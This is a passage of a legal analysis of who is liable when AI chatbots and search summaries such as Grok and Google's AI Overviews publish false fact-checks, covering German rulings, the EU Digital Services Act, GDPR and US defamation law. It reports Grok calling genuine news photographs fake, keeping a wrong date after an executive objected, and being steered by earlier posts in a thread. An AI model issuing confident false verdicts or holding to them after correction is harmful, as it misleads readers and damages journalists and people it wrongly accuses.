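Neither court awarded damages, which do require fault and have to be sought in ordinary proceedings. The Courier could get a German court order against the false verdict within weeks or months, but not compensation for the shop's cancelled advertising. The Munich findings would help it argue negligence. A court could well call a company careless if it can compare its answer with the sources and has not done so after two complaints. The company would reply with the kind of evidence OpenAI's expert gave in Georgia. Google said at the Munich hearing that liability would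 make AI in search impossible, but offered nothing to support this.

German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement even after the AI answer containing it has disappeared. They assume that a violation may happen again unless the company signs an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the statement. Google pointed out that the text had changed, but the judges replied that it had signed no undertaking and that, given how the system works, the old statements could return. Grok's quick retractions of the 2017 date would help xAI against MSNBC in the United States, but would not by themselves defeat a request for such an order in Germany.

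The company can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the Hamburg or Munich order, but only if it was at fault. It might avoid the fine if it had installed a sensible filter and its AI still produced the statement once. The Munich order is not limited to Germany, because the judges relied on EU rules under which other member states recognise such rulings.

For the larger publisher, the court banned eight of the ten statements it was asked to ban. It refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection company. That claim is not damaging enough to make Google prove it, so the publishers had to show it was false, and their sworn statement did not address it. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. Neither overview contained that sentence, so it was only a conclusion that readers might draw. An implied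 claim is unlawful only if it is a claim of fact and readers cannot avoid inferring it.

Both refusals matter when an AI fact-check gives only a date. "This video is from 2019" doesn't openly accuse anyone, so a German court might find it too harmless to shift the burden of proof. The Courier would then have to show that the date is wrong, which it could do easily. It would be harder to persuade the judges that readers could only conclude the paper had lied, since a careless editor might also have posted an old clip. If the chatbot adds that the paper is passing the video off as new, the accusation is explicit and the company has to prove it.

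The Munich court's treatment of opinions may help people whom a chatbot accuses of staging a scene. The court classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion because it mixes fact and judgment. German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions, but the court banned the sentence because it rested on an untrue fact, the link to the other firms. The court also reasoned that the sentence expressed nobody's conviction, since an algorithm had produced it. Google offered AI search mainly as a business, so its interest in free expression counted for less than a person's would.

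On this reasoning, the remark "this looks staged" about the bloodied survivor of the Bondi shooting would get less protection if it came from a chatbot than from a commentator, particularly if the chatbot's stated reasons were false. A developer could object that the court considered only the speaker's interest, when readers also benefit from a tool that exposes fake footage. The Mannheim court had counted the public's interest in information in favour of Correctiv, the newsroom that checked posts for Facebook.

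### Google's appeal

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal. Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not how AI Overviews basically work. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* noted that Google did not explain how the two differ. In a longer version of the statement, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, Google added that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate but that some "miss context or misinterpret web content".

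That concession fits the court's reasoning better than Google's. If the system misinterprets a page, the resulting sentence is not on the page, so it is hard to say that Google merely displayed someone else's content. An overall accuracy rate is also no defence in a dispute over one false sentence, though it could matter if a claimant sought damages for negligence.

No ruling on the appeal seems to have been published by December 2026. Because these are interim proceedings, the case can go no further than the Munich Higher Regional Court unless one side starts ordinary proceedings.

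### The Berlin ruling that went the other way

In LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin ruled for Google on 1 June 2026. When users asked Google for "scent twins", cheap imitations of well-known perfumes, AI Overviews and the chat-like AI Mode named the brands of a company from a perfume group, listed the imitations and linked to their sellers. The company said that Google was using its trademarks.

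The judges held that a normally informed and attentive user sees AI answers as only a new format for search results. Such a user understands that the AI summarises what it has found and does not expect Google to write its own content. Google did not need to distance itself from the text, and would not have needed to even if the AI had not referred to its source. The court also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content of an answer, since that depends on which published information matches the question.

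SKW Schwarz thinks the Munich and Berlin rulings can be reconciled. Liability under trademark law depends on whether a company uses a sign in its own advertising, while liability under the law of reputation depends on whether it made a false statement. The perfume texts also largely repeated the linked pages. These differences may well explain the results, but the courts' descriptions of the same product and users still conflict. The Munich court found that users of an AI Overview receive an answer from Google, while the Berlin court found that they receive other people's information in a new layout.

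The Munich description is more convincing for false statements. The Berlin court assumed that an answer depends entirely on what others have published, which cannot be true when nobody has published the claim. For example, no source has emerged for Grok's claim that the photograph from Gaza City came from Yemen. The Berlin ruling would help an AI company more when the answer accurately repeats a false post and links to it.

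The Berlin court also did not decide what happens after a complaint. The perfume company had sent Google a warning, but it expressly told the court that it was not suing Google for failing to act on notice. A news outlet in Berlin could still argue that Google, even as an indirect disturber, had to respond to a specific complaint.

The perfume company also sued under unfair competition law and lost, because a perfume distributor and a search engine do not compete. A news outlet would have a stronger case on this point, since it can lose readers to AI Overviews.

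### Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Hamm

The Frankfurt Regional Court considered that kind of harm in September 2025, when plastic surgeons objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, the judges rejected their application because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. But they noted Google's dominance in search and the visits websites lose to AI Overviews, and thought it entirely possible that an objectively wrong overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes this as a way for companies to use antitrust law against false AI texts.

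An outlet could try this against an AI Overview that calls its exclusive footage old, even if the overview contains no accusation. It would have to show that the text as a whole is false, not just one clumsy phrase. The route is much less promising against xAI, because the outlet would first have to show that xAI dominates a market.

The German rulings suggest that judges are unimpressed by the argument that a machine wrote the sentence. Vetrugno overstates how much the courts agree when he writes that Frankfurt, Hamburg, Munich and Hamm "keep arriving at the same place", since the surgeons lost in Frankfurt and the list leaves out Berlin.

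The order Campact obtained in Hamburg bound only the operator of the @grok account, but a Dutch case is a precedent for suing both a chatbot's developer and the platform together in a European court. In March 2026 an Amsterdam judge ordered that Grok stop generating non-consensual nude images and child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that the order binds X.AI, X Corp and X Internet Unlimited Company, each of which faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day of non-compliance, up to €10 million. The case did not concern false statements.

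The chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, told visitors that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but not specialists, and some of the specialist titles the bot gave them don't exist. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the bot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to *A chatbot gone astray*, a summary by the law firm HÄRTING. The case could take the question of whether companies are responsible for their chatbots' answers to the Federal Court of Justice.

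Aesthetify argued that an outside firm built the bot, that its training material contained no such error, and that the system worked on its own. The court treated the bot as a technical means of talking to customers, over which the company had enough control. Aesthetify showed that control after the complaint, when it switched the bot off and then added an instruction and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The false answers stopped, but Aesthetify still lost because it had refused to sign an undertaking.

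An outlet could use that evidence to argue that a developer can block a known falsehood. The developer would answer that filtering a word on a clinic's website is much easier than recognising a video on X after users have cropped, recaptioned and reposted it. That is a fair point about copies, but it doesn't apply to further questions under the outlet's own post, because X can identify that post exactly.

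CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm judgment as not final, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court. Vetrugno expects that court to revisit who is responsible for what an AI says. But the Hamm case is an easy one, because a clinic's chatbot that describes the clinic's own doctors to its customers plainly speaks for the clinic. The Federal Court could therefore uphold the ruling without deciding who is responsible for an AI verdict on somebody else's video.

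## What the Digital Services Act and other EU law add

A German court can order a company to stop repeating one false sentence, but only after somebody sues. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online services to look for serious risks in their own systems and reduce them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine those that don't. The Act does little for an outlet seeking compensation for one wrong verdict. It could do more about a chatbot that keeps making the same kind of mistake, but the Commission has not yet opened a case about false fact-checks.

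### Which AI fact-checks the strictest duties cover

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, shows 115.1 million users for X and 364 million for Google Search. The Commission designated both in April 2023. AI Overviews come under Google Search's designation because they are part of its results page, but the list does not include Google's Gemini app.

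ChatGPT joined the list on 31 August 2026 as a search engine with 159.1 million users, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. The duties may not apply directly when the model answers without searching the web. The two lawyers see a case for covering those answers anyway, because Article 34 of the Act extends to a service's "related systems". A reader who uploads a photograph and asks whether it is real could get either kind of answer.

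The same phrase matters for Grok. None of the three annual risk reports X has published assessed the chatbot, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission also treats Grok as built into X's platform. In its January 2026 announcement, reproduced by the South African news site IT-Online, the Commission said that Grok can "provide contextual information to users' posts", a description that fits a fact-check.

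### A chatbot that keeps calling war photographs fake

Suppose a chatbot on a designated platform tells users for several weeks of a war that real news agency photographs are fake or come from older conflicts. Grok did something similar with pictures from Gaza in 2025 and Iran in March 2026.

Article 34 requires the company to identify and assess systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. It would matter little whether the model invented a date or copied it from a user's mistaken note, as Grok may have done with the Boston footage, because relying on unapproved notes is also part of how the system works. That makes the Act simpler to apply here than defamation law or Section 230, where the origin of the error can decide the case.

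The company then has to match the harm to the risks that Article 34 lists. These include harm to fundamental rights, including "the freedom and pluralism of the media", and harm to civic discourse, elections and public security. False verdicts on war photographs fit both, because they make readers doubt accurate reporting and give them a false picture of the war. Article 34 also covers the spread of illegal content, but that fits less well, since "this photograph is from 2018" can be false without breaking any law. A false verdict that is legal can still fall under Article 34, because the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention the societal risks of disinformation separately from illegal content.

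Next the company must consider how likely and how severe the harm is. The figures given earlier allow a rough estimate for X. Grok publishes about 15,000 verdicts on images and videos in two months. If half of those images and videos were genuine and Grok wrongly rejected a fifth of the genuine ones, it would publish about 1,500 false verdicts. Most would reach few people, but some would spread as screenshots. People also ask Grok most often when the news is most confused. According to RTÉ, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the strikes on Iran, from a daily average of 1.27 million.

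X could replace this guesswork with its own records of which pictures users asked about and how many people saw each answer. It could also check a sample of the answers against the findings of professional newsrooms. The Act requires this work at least once a year and before a company deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. A function that lets anyone request a public verdict under any news post probably qualifies.

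Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. The most obvious measure here is to make the bot run a reverse image search before it dates a picture, show any older copy it finds, and say it can't date the picture if it finds none. The platform could also give newsrooms a way to submit original files, and apply a confirmed correction to every later question about the same picture. A general warning that the bot makes mistakes would be cheaper, but it is hard to call that effective when people turn to the bot because they are unsure.

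A recent case against Meta shows how the Commission might argue this. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission accused the company of not properly assessing the severity and probability of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. It said Meta had overlooked tactics that scammers used repeatedly, had learned too little as the risk persisted through four annual reports, and had given users poor tools for reporting the adverts.

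Much of that would also apply to Grok. It is known to get dates wrong, X's reports leave it out, and it kept its wrong date for the Tehran fire even after an X executive objected. The Commission would have more trouble showing scale. It found millions of scam adverts with billions of views, but nobody outside X can count Grok's false verdicts.

The DSA may help to fill that gap, because it gives researchers a right to data from designated services. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is using this right to study whether AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. The Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X undertook to improve their access within six months of July. If it does, researchers could measure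 how often Grok calls genuine news footage old.

### Why one false verdict may not be systemic

The Act does not define "systemic risk", and Villanueva notes that it is unclear when a harm becomes systemic and whether a single incident can qualify. The wording of Article 34 suggests that an ordinary error would not. A company breaks the rules by failing to assess or reduce a risk, and even a thoroughly tested chatbot will sometimes give a wrong answer. A company that never assessed its chatbot could be in breach before the chatbot made any mistakes.

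One error can still be useful evidence. If a bot dates a flood video from the fictional Harrow Creek Courier to 2019 without searching for an earlier copy, it will presumably do the same to other newspapers. An extreme error, such as Grok's wrong answer about the bombed school in Minab, might also matter by itself. That answer suited people who were denying the strike.

A regulator is unlikely to act over one weekly paper and one cancelled advertisement, so a European paper in the Courier's position would do better to give its screenshots to a press association, which could present a hundred dated examples from different newsrooms.

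### Reporting an AI answer under Article 16

Article 16 of the DSA requires services that host users' content to give anyone an easy way to report a specific item as illegal. The person must explain why it is illegal, give its exact location and state that the report is made in good faith. The service must confirm receipt, decide carefully and tell the person the result.

The notice procedure relies on the threat of losing the hosting exemption, which ends when a good enough notice gives a host the required knowledge. If other courts follow the Munich judges who refused Google that exemption, a company whose own AI wrote the statement would have no exemption to lose. It might still have good reasons to act on a notice, but it would lack the Act's main incentive.

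The standard for notices is also hard to apply to news. A notice establishes that a provider knew of illegal content only if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A false date on a flood video is a factual error, and it is unlawful only if it damages somebody's reputation or breaks some other rule. A moderator who receives the Courier's notice would have to decide whether the date is false and, if so, whether the error is unlawful.

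Removing a single AI answer also achieves less than removing a user's post. X can delete a Grok reply, but the bot may repeat the claim to the next person who asks, and an AI Overview has no permanent web address to report. It is also uncertain whether Google must accept Article 16 notices about AI Overviews, because the Act does not settle whether a search engine counts as a host.

An outlet should probably send the notice anyway. It costs nothing and leaves a dated record of the complaint, which Walters lacked in his suit against OpenAI. It also works as intended against people's copies of the verdict, such as the one a reader pasted into a local group. If the platform rejects the notice, the outlet can appeal internally and then go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

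### Complaints, compensation and fines

Article 53 lets users complain about breaches of the DSA to the Digital Services Coordinator, the responsible national authority, in the EU country where they are located or established. This includes business users, so AFP could complain in France about Grok's verdict on its photograph from Gaza City. MSNBC probably could not complain this way from New York, because it is outside the EU.

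The French authority would pass such a complaint to its Irish counterpart, because X's European company is in Ireland. Neither could decide it, because only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in *The Commission takes the lead*. National authorities also lose their powers over a suspected breach once the Commission opens proceedings about it. Complainants have a right to be heard and to learn the status of their complaint, but they cannot force the Commission to open a case.

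A German complaint about AI Overviews seems to have stalled this way. In September 2025 an alliance of media associations and campaign groups complained to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's coordinator, that the summaries keep readers away from news sites and so endanger the funding and diversity of the media. More than a year later, the Commission's list still showed no proceedings against Google Search. It recorded requests for information on 23 September and 10 October 2025, but these were probably not a response to the complaint, because the Commission sent requests to several other services on the same days. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, but that case concerns fair terms for publishers, not the accuracy of the summaries.

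Under Article 54, users can seek compensation for losses that a service causes by breaching the DSA, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) explains. A claim over a false verdict would be hard to win, because a paper in the Courier's position would have to prove that the company had neglected its duties and that a proper risk assessment would have prevented the false answer. The company could reply that even a well-tested bot makes mistakes, and it would hold nearly all the evidence.

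It is also unsettled whether Articles 34 and 35 give individuals any rights, since they protect society in general. Private claims have a better chance when the company owes a duty to the person suing. In July 2024, for example, an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, after X restricted his account without giving the explanation the DSA requires. An outlet suing over systemic risk would do best to wait until the Commission has found a breach, because national courts cannot contradict the Commission's decision.

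Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, though none of the money would go to the outlet. In 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplaces Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. The Commission can also make a company's promises binding. A binding promise to check older copies of a picture before dating it would help news organisations more than a fine.

### What the Commission is investigating

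The European Commission was asking about AI errors before Grok became widely used as a fact-checker. In March 2024 it sent questions about generative AI and false information to Google Search, Bing, X and five other services, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*. Two months later it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about Bing. The Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) lists AI "hallucinations" among the suspected problems and links them to civic discourse and elections. The Commission therefore already accepts that an AI's false answers can fall under Articles 34 and 35, but it has not tested the idea, since its list shows no formal proceedings against Bing.

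The European Commission's proceedings against X do not cover false verdicts on the news as such. The first case, opened in December 2023, includes the spread of illegal content and whether Community Notes work against information manipulation, according to the Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission decided part of that case in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" badges, keeping an inadequate register of adverts, and shutting out researchers. The investigation into information manipulation continues, according to the Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

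X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it would defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The Commission opened the second case, about Grok itself, on 26 January 2026, after users had made the bot produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the risks as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. The list does not include media freedom, civic discourse or false fact-checks.

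One allegation in that case could still help news organisations. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before deploying them. If X did not, the failure covers Grok's answers about news as well as its images. A ruling that X must assess Grok would require the company to consider false verdicts in its next report, even if the decision dealt only with images.

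The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle asks what it could achieve on disinformation if it cannot enforce the rules over child abuse images, which almost everyone agrees are illegal. That is a fair worry, although a missing risk report should be easier to prove than the effect of false verdicts on public debate.

### The free-expression objection

Critics fear that a regulator with authority over "civic discourse" will decide what is true. The fear is plausible here because a wrong date is usually lawful speech, and if the Commission could fine a company whose chatbot gave too many wrong dates, the company would have a reason to adopt the Commission's view of which dates were wrong. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, supports enforcing the DSA against X but wants the Commission to protect free expression and due process in its investigations.

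Enforcement could also harm the outlets it was meant to help. The Commission's older case against X is partly about whether the platform does enough against manipulation. If regulators punish a company only for the fakes it misses, its easiest response is to make its bot label more pictures as fake, including some genuine ones.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act arguably regulate how a system works, not which answers it may give. The Commission could ask X how often Grok gives genuine pictures the wrong date, and what the bot checks before dating one, without taking a position on any war. Newsrooms can usually establish afterwards when and where a picture was taken, so X and its auditors can measure the error rate against facts that neither X nor the Commission chose. Article 35 also requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, which include those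 of a photographer whose work the platform's own bot has wrongly called fake.

This works for dates, places and whether an image is synthetic, but much less well for verdicts such as "misleading", where the correct answer would have to be somebody's judgement. The Commission would be wise to leave those verdicts alone.

### Data protection

The DSA leaves personal data to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects living people but not companies. The Courier could not use the GDPR, but a European in the position of its photographer, Dana Reyes, might. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and people can demand that an organisation correct or erase false data about them. They can also complain to a data protection authority without paying a lawyer, and seek damages in court.

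The false statement has to relate to the person. A claim that a shooting victim faked his wounds plainly does, but "This video is from 2019" is less clear. The EU's Court of Justice reads the requirement broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. Reyes could argue that a verdict on a photograph published under her name relates to her in the same way.

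The best-known complaint of this kind concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The crimes never happened, but the answer included true details such as his home town. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority, asking it to fine OpenAI and make the company delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and had stopped repeating the story, but noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model.

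Erasing an error in a fact-check is harder than erasing one in a biography. If the bot made up the date when the user asked, there may be no stored error to erase, only a tendency to guess. The GDPR would be most useful against a public reply that stays online, which X can delete or correct. X could invoke the freedom of expression and information exception to the right of erasure, but that argument is weak once the claimant has proved the statement false.

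Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been investigating Grok since April 2025. RTÉ reports that the inquiry concerns whether xAI lawfully used Europeans' posts to train the model, so it will not settle what happens when Grok makes a false claim about someone.

### The AI Act and product liability

The EU's AI Act offers an injured outlet almost nothing. Its heaviest duties apply to systems used in areas such as recruitment, policing and credit, which do not normally include chatbots that answer questions about the news. Its transparency rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but people who tag @grok already know that. The Munich court found that the Act gave the two publishers no claim against Google. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

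The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and does not require proof of fault, but it does not cover damage to reputation or lost advertising income. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they did not use professionally. The directive's recitals also exclude purely financial loss as a ground for liability.

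That leaves people whom a false verdict has made ill, such as a survivor who needs treatment after thousands of strangers call him an actor. Even he would face the objection that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice refused to treat wrong health advice in a newspaper as a defective product, although a reader had followed it and suffered a skin reaction. The survivor could answer that he is complaining about defective software, which the new directive covers. A court would then have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer is a defect in the software or merely information it supplied.

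## Who would answer for the Boston footage error, party by party

As of December 2026, no news organisation appears to have sued, threatened to sue or filed a formal complaint over an AI verdict that its reporting was fake. The nearest case is the Indian news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, which is mainly about copyright. According to Tech.co's *Indian News Agency Calls OpenAI Out for Content Abuse*, ANI also complained of invented interviews attributed to it, including a conversation with the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi that never took place. The Boston error was different because MSNBC lost credit for footage it had broadcast that day.

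Rulings on related facts still allow a reasoned guess about what would happen if MSNBC, since renamed MS NOW, sued everyone who helped spread the false date of 2017. The one-year deadline for defamation claims in New York, California and Texas passed in October 2026, but Massachusetts, where the rally took place, allows three years. German courts would probably not hear a dispute over English posts about Boston, so the German answers below assume a private German news channel, a rally in Berlin and the same posts in German.

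### Whether a wrong date is about the broadcaster

The draft Community Note that seems to have started the error did not name MSNBC in any of its reported wording. American courts take seriously the rule that a statement must be about the claimant. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court rejected a city commissioner's argument that criticism of the police was criticism of him because he supervised them.

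MSNBC would have to argue that anyone who believes the pictures are eight years old will conclude that the channel lied. Some courts make that harder to argue. In *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a claimant who relies on an implication must point to language suggesting that the author intended or endorsed it. A bare date doesn't suggest either. The German rule on implied claims is about as strict, and the Munich publishers lost one of their requests because of it.

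A claim for injurious falsehood avoids this problem, because the false statement only has to be about the claimant's product, here the clip. But the claimant usually has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it caused a specific financial loss, such as a customer cancelling a licence for the footage. Even an inaccurate statement may not meet the fault requirement. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a magazine had reported that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker wandered "about the room", when it had moved along the wall. The Supreme Court agreed that the evidence did not establish actual malice.

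MSNBC has no known loss, so this claim would fail against every defendant. Section 824 of the German Civil Code requires less fault, since carelessness is enough when someone spreads a false statement of fact that endangers another's credit or livelihood. The statement must still concern the claimant fairly directly.

### The contributor behind the note

The operator of the bot that drafted the note could not easily use Section 230 as a defense. Even if another company's language model wrote the words, the operator set up the bot to write notes and submitted its output, which probably makes the operator at least partly responsible for developing the information.

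X showed the draft only to the contributors who rate notes, but that legally counts as publication. The larger harm came from screenshots, all of which carried the words "Not shown on X". American courts generally hold an original speaker responsible for repetition they could reasonably have expected, but the operator could reply that X's rating system exists to hold back bad drafts.

MSNBC would also have to find out who the operator is. X requires contact details from AI note writers, so it may know who that is. But American courts protect anonymous speakers from claimants with weak cases. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court required a town councilman to produce enough evidence to reach a jury before he could unmask an online critic, though he did not have to prove malice at that stage.

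MSNBC's claim would most likely fail because the network would almost certainly have to prove actual malice, and there is no sign that the operator read the draft before the bot submitted it.

A German court could order the operator to stop regardless of fault, particularly if it followed the Hamm judges who treated a clinic's chatbot as the clinic's own conduct. The channel would still have to persuade the court that the date amounted to an accusation against it. There is a decent policy argument against holding note writers liable, because British and German contributors have no Section 230 protection and a few lawsuits could persuade many of them to stop writing notes. X told British MPs that 705,555 posts carried a Community Note in 2025 and that more than 71,000 people in the United Kingdom were contributors.

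### X and xAI

Mergers have made it harder to tell which company to sue. xAI, which developed Grok, merged with X in March 2025, seven months before the rally, and SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product has described the app as "Acquired by xAI, a Product by SpaceXAI, a division of SpaceX".

The companies' contracts suggest that Grok's replies on X are X's service, running an affiliate's model. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) name a Nevada company, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, as the provider of Grok, but exclude the use of Grok on X, which X's terms cover. X's developer documents identify X as X Corp. for most of the world and as X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, for the EU, the United Kingdom and a few neighbouring countries. The Hamburg court nevertheless held xAI responsible because xAI operated the @grok account.

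MSNBC would therefore do best to sue both X Corp. and whichever company has inherited xAI's liabilities. SpaceX is a less promising target, because Fortune (2026) describes xAI as its subsidiary, and a parent company isn't normally liable for what its subsidiary publishes.

X would probably try to move the case to Texas. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 9 October, disputes with users outside Europe would go to Texas courts under Texas law, without a jury where the law allows. It said X's affiliates could also rely on these rules. MSNBC could answer that its complaint concerns what Grok told other people, not its own use of X, and that the terms came a year after the error.

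Section 230 would protect X from liability for the draft note and for users' posts about it. It probably would not protect X for what Grok itself wrote, since the judge in *Bouck v. Meta* treated text from Meta's advertising tool as Meta's creation. X's best reply is that the false year came from the note's author and Grok only repeated it.

If MSNBC got past that, it would lose on actual malice, because Grok started retracting the date within hours and there is no report that MSNBC complained to X or xAI before then.

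MSNBC's best evidence comes from July 2025, when xAI apologised for Grok's antisemitic replies and announced that it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse" (Browning, 2026). The @grok account had blamed the influence of earlier posts in a thread, so MSNBC could argue that xAI knew, three months before Boston, how easily other people's posts could influence the bot's answers. This would be useful evidence of negligence, but it might not prove malice. Mark Walters lost on malice in Georgia because he could only show that OpenAI knew of a general weakness, not of the particular answer.

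In Germany, xAI would struggle to defend itself if Grok had written that the channel was passing off old pictures as new. The Hamburg and Munich rulings suggest that a court would order xAI to stop making the accusation, even without proof of fault. xAI would have to prove the accusation true, which it could not do because the accusation is false. If Grok gave only the year, the outcome is uncertain. X could more easily argue that it is a host, which normally has to act only once it receives a specific complaint. Damages from either company would require fault and a provable loss.

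### The user who asked

A person who replies "@grok is this real?" has not claimed that anything is fake. In *Chapin*, a US case about a newspaper's questions about a charity for soldiers, the court refused to treat a question as an accusation. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also distinguishes genuine questions from statements of fact, but it treats rhetorical questions as statements. A user who asks why MSNBC keeps faking its crowds assumes that it does, and so risks liability in both the United States and Germany.

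MSNBC could not base a libel claim on the clause in X's terms that makes users responsible for "any inputs, prompts, outputs", because that clause is part of a contract between the user and X. The wording comes from a January 2026 version quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online contracts.

The separate terms for the Grok app go further by requiring users to cover SpaceXSI's losses from claims connected with their use of the service and its output. In theory, someone who shares the app's verdict on a news video could owe the company money if that led to a claim. A judge would probably be reluctant to apply that term to someone who asked an honest question, and enforcing it would discourage a habit that Elon Musk has recommended.

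### The user who posted a screenshot

In both countries, repeating a libel is ordinarily a new libel, and naming the original source is no defence. An American radio host who read the false note on air as fact could be liable for it. Section 230 replaced that rule online, because it protects the "user" of an online service as well as the provider.

*Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) is the leading case. Ilena Rosenthal, a health campaigner, had used internet discussion groups to share someone else's article accusing a Canadian doctor of stalking, and she refused to withdraw it after a complaint. The California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected her even if she knew the accusation was false. The judges admitted the result was troubling but said only Congress could change it. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), New Hampshire's highest court applied the same protection to people who had retweeted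 a false claim about a teacher.

Someone who posted only a screenshot of the Boston note would therefore be safe from liability in the United States. The same should be true of a screenshot of Grok's reply. To use the defence, the user would have to argue that xAI created the reply, which MSNBC also needs to prove against xAI.

The protection does not cover what users add. *Barrett* did not decide how much a reposter may add and still be protected. In *Phan v. Pham* (2010), a California appeal court protected a man who had forwarded a defamatory email with the introduction that everything would "come out to the daylight", because his own words defamed nobody.

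*Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* (Jacobson and Tuquero, 2025) quotes a widely copied post from the X account ThePatriotOasis, which alleged that MSNBC "purposely wanted to portray a massive turnout". The post accuses MSNBC by name of deliberate deceit, so neither Section 230 nor the dispute over whom a wrong date refers to would help the account's owner. This is MSNBC's strongest claim under American law. "The biggest FRAUD in American history" might pass as exaggeration, as "Hoax Alert" did when Candace Owens sued over it, but whether the channel aired old footage is a question of fact.

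MSNBC would still have to prove actual malice. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to check is not enough unless the speaker had serious doubts. The evidence here is unusually good, though, because the screenshot itself showed that X had not published the note and contradicted the charge about turnout. The post attributed its fraud charge to unnamed "analysts", and a jury could infer malice if the owner made them up. The outcome would depend on the owner's messages and testimony, and even if MSNBC won, the owner might not be able to pay.

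German law protects reposters much less. The Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt held in 2015 that a user does not adopt a Facebook post's contents just by sharing it, but in 2017 the Dresden court found that a user who had recommended the post he shared had made it his own. Posting the screenshot with the words "caught red-handed" would almost certainly count as adoption. The usual first step is a lawyer's letter demanding a promise not to repeat the claim, and the reposter may have to pay for the letter.

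Private individuals in Germany have one defence, from a 1991 constitutional ruling in a dispute between Bayer and activist shareholders. They may repeat damaging claims from uncorrected press reports without having to prove them. The defence depends on the trust that people are entitled to place in the press, so a court would have to extend it to claims from a chatbot. The user's argument for that gets stronger as companies promote chatbots more heavily as fact-checkers.

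### The senator

MSNBC would have trouble suing Ted Cruz because his post accused "Dems" of dishonesty and did not mention the channel. Courts rarely let members of a group as large as a political party sue over an insult to the group. Senator Elizabeth Warren is the only person he arguably singled out, because he was resharing her post.

Section 230 would not cover Cruz's accusation, since the words were his own. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress, but only for legislative work. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a senator had mocked federal funding for a scientist's research. The Supreme Court held that the clause covered a speech in the Senate but not the senator's newsletters and press releases. A post on X is much closer to a newsletter than to a Senate speech.

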